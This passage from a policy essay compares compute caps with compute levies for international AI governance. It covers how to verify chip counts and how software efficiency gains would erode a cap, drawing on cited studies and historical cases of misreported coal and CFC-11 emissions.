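The national carbon account that Gollier and Tirole favour uses the same arithmetic, but an inspector has to calculate coal use from the other entries because the coal has been burned. Chips are still there after use, so an inspector can count them directly. They also have serial numbers, so the inspector can distinguish a chip moved from another data centre from a new one.

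Chips come in whole numbers, so a chip register should avoid the measurement errors that occur even in nuclear accounting. In 2003 Japan disclosed that 25 years of plutonium records at its Tokai reprocessing plant were 206 kilograms short. That was about 3% of the plutonium the plant had separated, and the IAEA estimates that eight kilograms is enough for a bomb. The government later reduced the discrepancy to 59 kilograms after recalculating how much plutonium had gone into waste.

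But chips are much easier to move than coal. The country in the earlier example burned 85 million tons of coal, and hiding 1% of that would mean hiding about five large shiploads. A server with eight H100s weighs around 130 kilograms, so 10,000 H100s, worth about $300 million, would weigh about 160 tons in their servers and fit into two cargo planes.

A fuel account gives a good estimate of emissions because nearly all the carbon in burned coal ends up in the air. A chip account shows how much computing a country could do, but not how the chips are used. An owner may leave a chip idle, rent it to a hospital or use it to train a model that the agreement forbids. This doesn't matter for a cap on chips held, but checking a cap on training runs also requires evidence of how the chips were used.

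### The methods and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues break verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that owners describe their computing accurately, that this computing follows the rules, that known data centres do no other large-scale computing, and that no large collections of chips are hidden. The system is about as strong as the weakest of these checks, since a cheating state would exploit whichever was easiest to evade. Under a cap on chips, inspectors would not need to check how the chips are used, but would still have to verify the declared stock and search for hidden chips.

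For the full set of tasks, Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could back one another up. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, one to record data passing between chips and the other to measure things like power draw. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues consider only rules on thousands of chips working for months. They think states could eventually become confident in this system, but much of the technology does not exist yet or has never faced a serious attempt to defeat it.

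*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that states' willingness to make agreements can depend on whether they can check compliance. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the paper covers methods including a register of chip locations, inspections of chip factories and data centres, and devices on or near the chips.

**Supply records** are available now. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest tracing a random sample of chips through licences, invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records. This is cheap compared with travelling to data centres, and software could do much of the reading, but people can forge documents. Chips may also pass from Nvidia to a server builder, a distributor and then a small reseller abroad, which may not have to show its books to a foreign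 auditor. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low.

Inspectors can use **satellite images** without permission from the country under inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test in which software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in such images but missed all four smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site holds about 10,000 H100s and has cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building, while smaller sites look much like other commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis with public data, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

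**Electricity data** have a similar limit. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do aluminium smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency miners, so inspectors can use a power reading to decide where to look but not to determine what is there. Ansari found no published study of how often power data would wrongly identify AI training.

**Inspections** settle many of these doubts but require sending skilled people into sensitive buildings. Avellar and Grunewald rate them highly effective but would reserve them for risky cases. Inspectors also need to know what they should find. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, has records of cumulative shipments but usually lacks current inventories. A national register would fill that gap. Video inspections are cheaper but easier to stage.

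**Location checks** measure how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald think the checks could be ready in about a year, at fairly low cost and with little intrusion. They cannot locate a chip that is switched off in a crate or a warehouse.

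**External sensors** would let inspectors monitor chip use. Manufacturers could design them for security and fit them to existing chips, but precise checks might require millions of them, one for every chip. Fewer sensors would mean larger errors. Baker and colleagues also say software for interpreting the readings is still an unsolved problem.

**On-chip reporting** would be the most informative method but is among the least ready. H100s already count their own operations, but Nvidia designed these counters to help engineers find faults, not to resist tampering by a government. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. A proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) relies on such hardware to report computation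 to an international agency as well as to the chips' custodians.

**Staff** can reveal hidden chips and forbidden uses. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and large AI projects have involved many people. Meta's Llama 3 paper, for example, credits 529 contributors. Nobody knows how well these methods would work against a small, loyal and closely watched team, and Baker and colleagues warn that the methods will weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

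| Method | Readiness | Cost | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply records | In use | Low | Low, though it requires commercial documents |
| Satellite images | In use, reliable for sites above 10 MW | Low per site | None on the ground |
| Electricity data | In use for rough detection | Low, since meters exist | Moderate, since utilities must share data |
| On-site inspections | In use | High | High |
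| Location checks | About a year away | Fairly low | Low |
| External sensors | Needs research and manufacture | High | High, with devices inside data centres |
| On-chip reporting | Years away | Very high if old chips need replacing | Potentially very high without strong privacy protection |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready, but of uncertain effect | Low | Moderate |

The methods that are ready mostly count things, while those that would measure operations are mostly still in development. Ansari similarly concludes that, for treaties in general, the tools needed most are the least mature. Software can already tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power use and network traffic, but researchers obtained that result from data centres whose operators were not trying to mislead anyone.

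Counting chips also gives away fewer secrets. A full record of a training run could expose a company's code, data and finished model, whereas a chip register shows where its hardware is. That could still help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that newer tools could make rules on AI credible without requiring states or companies to reveal their secrets. Until those tools are ready, the parties would have to reveal less under a cap on chips than under a cap on operations.

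### How good the count is today

The most complete public count of frontier AI chips comes from the research group Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI estimates a world total of 20.2 million and traces 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace much of the remainder and leave around a million chips, about 5% of the total, unaccounted for.

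Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are. Epoch has identified the sites of only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities and relied on public information. A government could require owners to disclose the locations. Scher and colleagues think that cooperating states could register every cluster above 10,000 H100s on the first day of an agreement, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They expect the smallest clusters covered by the draft to take until the second year.

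Smuggling makes the count less certain. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought in between 100,000 and 1 million H100s. The gap of 900,000 between those figures is small relative to the world's 20.2 million chips but large relative to the 1.12 million that Epoch attributes to China. The comparison with China matters more because a cap would probably apply country by country.

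Nvidia designs most AI chips, so its sales records would be a main source for the opening stock. Those records are much less useful once a distributor has resold the chips. Avellar and Grunewald explain that, under American export rules, Nvidia is responsible for what happens after a resale only if it knows that the reseller intends to divert the chips, although it must ask questions if there are warning signs.

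Inspectors can also count the right number of machines without noticing that some are fake. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that non-working copies replaced servers that had already gone to China. Inspectors therefore have to test whether equipment works, not just read its labels.

These cases show how chips disappear when no one keeps a complete register. Under export controls, officials in one country try to follow goods that private companies resell abroad, and China has no duty to help them. BIS is also short of staff and modern technology. Far fewer new chips should go missing under an agreement that monitors factories and requires approval for transfers. It would not recover the old ones, so a state that began with 200,000 undeclared chips could keep them until they wore out. But chips are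 useful for only a few years, so a hidden stock that its owner cannot replenish would matter less each year.

Whether a 5% error is tolerable depends on the cap's purpose. If the cap is meant to keep the world's stock below a certain level, a 5% error is minor. It is much smaller than the error in the earlier carbon tax example, where offsetting had reduced the tax from $50 to $10 but the OECD's published rate would have been about $30. If the cap is meant to ensure that nobody has a secret cluster, the same 5% could be decisive. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding a site at the top of that range would be difficult.

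Rules on research and everyday use would be even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that monitoring declared chips gives no information about undeclared ones. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor virtually every relevant cluster to be confident that nobody was using a model for forbidden research.

### When official quantities are wrong

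Physical quantities, like taxes, can be misreported. In 2015 China published new energy statistics showing that it had burned up to 17% more coal a year than it had previously reported. For 2012 the difference was about 600 million tons, enough to release more carbon dioxide than Germany emitted. A national economic census had found gaps in the earlier data, especially the data from small companies.

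The revision would have been a serious problem for a carbon cap, though it is not evidence that Beijing had deliberately deceived other countries. Most of China's coal came from its own mines, so its trading partners had no matching records. There had been a warning in *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories* (Guan et al., 2012), which found that provincial energy statistics for 2010 implied 1.4 billion tons more carbon dioxide than the national ones. Chip inspectors could similarly compare company registers, national totals and chipmakers' sales. They would have fewer small owners to check, since most AI chips are in a fairly small number of large data centres, but a state with its own chip industry could still understate its output.

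A second case involved CFC-11, a banned gas that destroys the ozone layer and was once widely used in foam insulation. The Montreal Protocol required countries to end production by 2010, and they reported that they had. But in 2018 Montzka and colleagues, who measure the gas at stations far from its sources, reported that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tons a year, or 25%, after 2012. The following year Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about 18,000 tons below their 2014 to 2018 average.

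Scientists found the extra gas even though no national report, customs record or factory visit had revealed it. They could do so because CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere, has no natural source and stays there for decades, so anyone with the right instruments can measure it without asking the country that released it. Even carbon dioxide is harder to check this way, because forests and oceans absorb and release so much of it.

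No single instrument can measure the world's compute use the way an observatory in Hawaii can track carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Chips draw power and give off heat, but these effects are local, and they are much the same whether a chip is training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather. If a country and its chip makers both gave false figures, other states would have to rely on suppliers' records, satellite images, intelligence or insiders willing to talk.

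## What a verified compute cap would leave uncontrolled

Inspectors could count every chip in a country correctly and still not know how capable its AI systems were becoming. Capability depends on effective compute:

**effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of the software that uses it**

Suppose a country stays at its limit of one million chips while its developers learn to get the same results from half as many operations. Its effective compute doubles, even though every chip is accounted for and nobody has broken the agreement.

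### Paying for software instead of chips

A government could offset a compute cap by paying for improvements in software efficiency. If an agreement cut a country's compute from 100 units to 70, software that was 43% more efficient would bring effective compute back to 100. The government could support this work with research grants, free data or tax credits. Ireland and other countries already subsidize research through tax credits, so this would not require a new kind of subsidy.

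Subsidizing research into software efficiency is the closest counterpart to fiscal offsetting under a cap, though it works less reliably. A refund cancels a levy as soon as the government pays it, whereas research takes time and may fail. Other countries can also benefit when researchers publish a technique or change jobs. But other states would find it harder to object to the subsidy than to a secret refund, because better software doesn't breach a limit on chips, while a secret refund violates the spirit of a common levy. Developers would also work on efficiency without a subsidy, because a cap makes each permitted chip-hour more valuable, so nobody could tell how much of the gain came from the subsidy.

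A cap on compute also does little about models that already exist. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If a developer had already trained a dangerous model, the developer's government might be unable to prove to other states that every copy had been deleted.

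### How fast software improves

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. Because many of the models had taken different tests, Ho and colleagues fitted a curve that puts each model's capability and each test's difficulty on one scale. A model scores 50% on a test when its capability equals the test's difficulty.

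They then related a model's capability *C* to the number of operations *F* used to train it:

**C = k × ln F + b**

Here *k* measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* separately, using three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta had trained models of different sizes in the same way, so differences in capability came from compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

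The result depends heavily on *k*. The Llama 2 family alone gives a gain of about fourfold a year, Llama 3.1 gives about twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The table shows how long software would take to make up for a cut in compute at three of these rates.

| Yearly efficiency gain | 30% cut | Halving | Tenfold cut |
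|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.9 months | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 6× | 2.4 months | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| 60× | 1.0 month | 2.0 months | 6.7 months |

Even the slowest of these rates would undo a halving in less than eight months. But progress might be slower when compute is scarce. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public methods and data from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. These models used at most 10¹⁹ operations, and the experiment left out the later stages of training and anything companies keep secret, so it probably understates progress at the frontier.

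Some techniques help large training runs much more than small ones, which can inflate estimates of software progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A developer trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 software would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, a gain of about 3.3. If the developer had instead used 10²⁵ operations, as it did in 2025, the old software would have needed only 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a gain of 2.5. Davidson expects the real difference to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. The difference could be larger under a cap that forced developers back to much smaller runs.

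### What Anthropic disclosed

Companies usually keep their training compute secret, but Anthropic released some information in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 机器之心, reports that Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

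Two of the proposed treaties compared earlier would limit training runs to 10²⁷ operations. Anthropic could have used ten times as much compute on each of those Claude models without breaking such a limit. The models also fall below the 10²⁶-operation threshold that California and New York use for safety duties. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said this threshold could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

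The disclosure also worried people who favour verified limits. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum discussion, backslashN (2026) called it bad news for agreements that rely on compute verification. The plan in *AI 2040* would make software advances public, assuming that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters can exploit them, publication would also help secret projects. Another participant replied that the disclosure referred only to "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones could have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

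Kaplan's figures are better evidence against limits on single training runs than against limits on chips. Kaplan still described compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. A limit on chips would cover all of these uses, but a limit on single runs would miss most of them.

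A limit on training runs would also miss the compute a company uses to run a finished model. Many models do better on a task when they can work on it longer. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that some now keep improving well beyond the most compute they used on any one task in training. A company under a chip limit could still concentrate its chips on a few important tasks, but it would have to take them from other work.

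### Whether a cap would slow the research

Developers need chips to test their ideas, so a cap might reduce software progress as well as physical compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

**software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

If a developer's research compute fell by half and its labour stayed the same, progress would slow by 27%. A sixfold yearly gain would become about 3.7-fold, and software progress would take 6.3 months instead of 4.6 to make up for the halving. A tenfold cut would slow progress by 65%, and making up for it would take more than three and a half years instead of 15 months. The effects of deep cuts would therefore last much longer than the earlier table suggests.

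A government could respond by paying for more researchers. In this model, it would need 76% more labour to cancel the effect of halving research compute, and over six times the original labour to cancel a tenfold cut. If AI systems did the research, they would need chips too, so halving the chips would halve both labour and compute. That would halve progress, at least until better software let the remaining chips do more research.

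The main weakness of this reply is that a cap on all chips need not reduce the number used for research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that uses 66% of its compute to develop new capabilities. If a cap cut that company's compute from 100 units to 70, the company could still use 66 units for research by serving fewer customers.

Dean and Larsen therefore propose limiting the share of compute that goes to capability research, for example to 20%. In Tadepalli's model, a cut from 66 units to 20 would slow progress by about 42%. But checking this limit would be much harder than counting chips, because inspectors would need records of what each chip-hour was for and rules to separate capability research from other work. Dean and Larsen consider basic company logs too easy to manipulate and think that stronger audits could hold the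 error to about 6%.

Research suggests that even strict compute caps would leave plenty of room for algorithmic innovation. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100 chips, or to the total compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nine needed hardly any compute to test. MIRI's draft treaty would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so researchers could do much of this work without inspection.

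That study probably underestimates how much compute research takes. It counts the experiments in published papers but not failed attempts, and it often leaves out later tests of whether a technique works at full scale. The compute used to develop new techniques was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. But researchers short of chips would try to use them more carefully. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also finds that some advances do not depend on compute, so models could improve even if the compute supply stopped growing.

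Evidence from inside a leading company is harder to interpret. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speedup to help from AI.

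Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Accounting for those chips brings AI's share below half and strengthens the case for limiting research compute. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that the missing material includes the bottleneck analysis, which would have shown most directly whether a chip shortage could slow the work.

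Barnett thinks governments would have to restrict some AI research if they wanted to hold back progress for more than a few months. Interviews with staff could help inspectors check those restrictions too, since fairly few people can advance the frontier, but a government might refuse access to classified programmes.

### Why a levy has the same problem

Better software also weakens a levy on operations or chip-hours, as Irwin and colleagues pointed out about a tax on FLOP. At a levy of 50 cents per chip-hour, a job that takes six chip-hours is taxed $3. If efficiency rises sixfold each year, the same job takes one chip-hour after a year and is taxed 50 cents. To keep the tax at $3, governments would have to raise the levy to $3 per chip-hour after one year and $18 after two.

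A levy could allow physical compute to grow as software improves. If AI work becomes six times cheaper and customers want ten times as much of it, companies will need more chips. They can buy them under a levy, but under a cap the permit price rises instead. If customers want only three times as much work, companies will need fewer chips under either policy. Efficiency gains are therefore a reason to doubt how long a compute cap would work, but not a reason to prefer a levy on compute.

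### Lowering the cap over time

Governments could respond to better software by lowering the cap. To hold effective compute steady while efficiency rises sixfold a year, they would have to reduce a limit of 10²⁵ operations to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ after one year and 2.8 × 10²³ after two. If the cap applied to chips, owners would have to switch off five of every six chips still running each year.

Such reductions would soon make chips harder to count. MIRI's threshold of 16 unmonitored H100s would fall to fewer than three after a year and less than one after two. Barnett expects compute controls to become unworkable if a single consumer chip is ever enough to train a dangerous model.

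The parties would also have to agree on how fast to lower the limit. If they assumed a sixfold annual gain and the true figure was threefold, the limit would be four times too strict after two years. If it was twentyfold, the limit would be about 11 times too loose. Both rates are within the range that Ho and colleagues report. With a fixed schedule, the parties wouldn't have to renegotiate the rate each year, but they would keep any error in their initial estimate.

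Measuring efficiency each year would require data that a chip inspector does not collect, such as how much compute each developer used and how capable the resulting model was. Public test results would arrive too late, because companies hold their newest models internally before releasing them. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, while its best released model scored 179.4.

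OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss usually means a better model, but Kaplan objects that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the stronger model.

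Developers could also make their loss look worse without harming the final product. Kaplan thinks a broad capability score would be harder to cheat on, because developers would have to sell a worse model or lie to auditors. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Anthropic would combine several tests and give independent evaluators access to companies' internal work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute.

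These measurements could work for companies that volunteer them, but an international cap would give governments a reason to dispute them, since each result could determine how many chips their companies had to switch off. The parties would then be arguing over an estimate again, much as they would over a net carbon price, although they could still check the number of chips separately.

### A weakened levy and a leaky cap

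A simple example shows how much hidden compute a cap could tolerate before it did worse than a levy that governments had partly cancelled. Suppose companies would use 100 units of compute without any policy, and use one unit less for every cent that a levy adds to the price of a chip-hour:

**compute used = 100 − effective levy in cents**

Governments want to reduce this to 70 units, so they can charge 30 cents or set a cap of 70. If offsetting and lax collection leave only a tenth of the levy, as in the earlier 50-cent example, companies pay 3 cents and use 97 units. If companies under the cap hide compute equal to 10% of the limit, they use 77 units. The cap would do worse than the levy only if they hid more than 27 units, or 39% of the limit.

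| Share of the levy that remains | Compute used under the levy | Hidden compute that would make the cap equally weak |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 27 units (39% of the limit) |
| 50% | 85 | 15 units (21%) |
| 67% | 80 | 10 units (14%) |
| 90% | 73 | 3 units (4%) |

The result depends on how much of the levy governments cancel, and cancelling nine tenths of it is an extreme case. Existing American tax breaks would offset about a third of a 25% levy on chips, leaving the 67% shown in the table. The cap would still do better than the levy unless companies hid compute equal to more than 14% of the limit. If hidden compute equalled 5% of the limit, which is close to the share of the world's chips that might remain untraced, the levy would do better only if governments cancelled less than about 12% of it.

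The example assumes a linear demand curve that does not change over time. It leaves out the cost of each policy, the difficulty of dividing a cap among countries, and the chance that a state will abandon the agreement. It also leaves out software progress. If software makes compute six times as effective each year, a perfectly enforced cut from 100 units to 70 delays any given level of effective compute by about ten weeks. The leaky cap delays it by less than eight weeks, and the weakened levy by six days. The delay would be longer if compute would otherwise have grown. If compute would have doubled within a year, a perfectly enforced cap of 70 would put effective compute about seven months behind by the end of that year.

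The example also treats every unit of compute as equally dangerous, which favours the cap. The 27 extra units under the weakened levy would probably go to many ordinary uses, while someone who hides seven units may be doing what the agreement was meant to prevent. If each hidden unit were more than about four times as dangerous as an ordinary one, the leaky cap would leave more danger than the weakened levy.

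Secret training is a realistic worry, because inspectors might fail to find a site with 10,000 H100s. At the speed that MIRI's draft assumes, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. A levy would not prevent such a project either, because a developer could train the same model openly and lawfully by paying the tax. Other governments would then be more likely to know about it.
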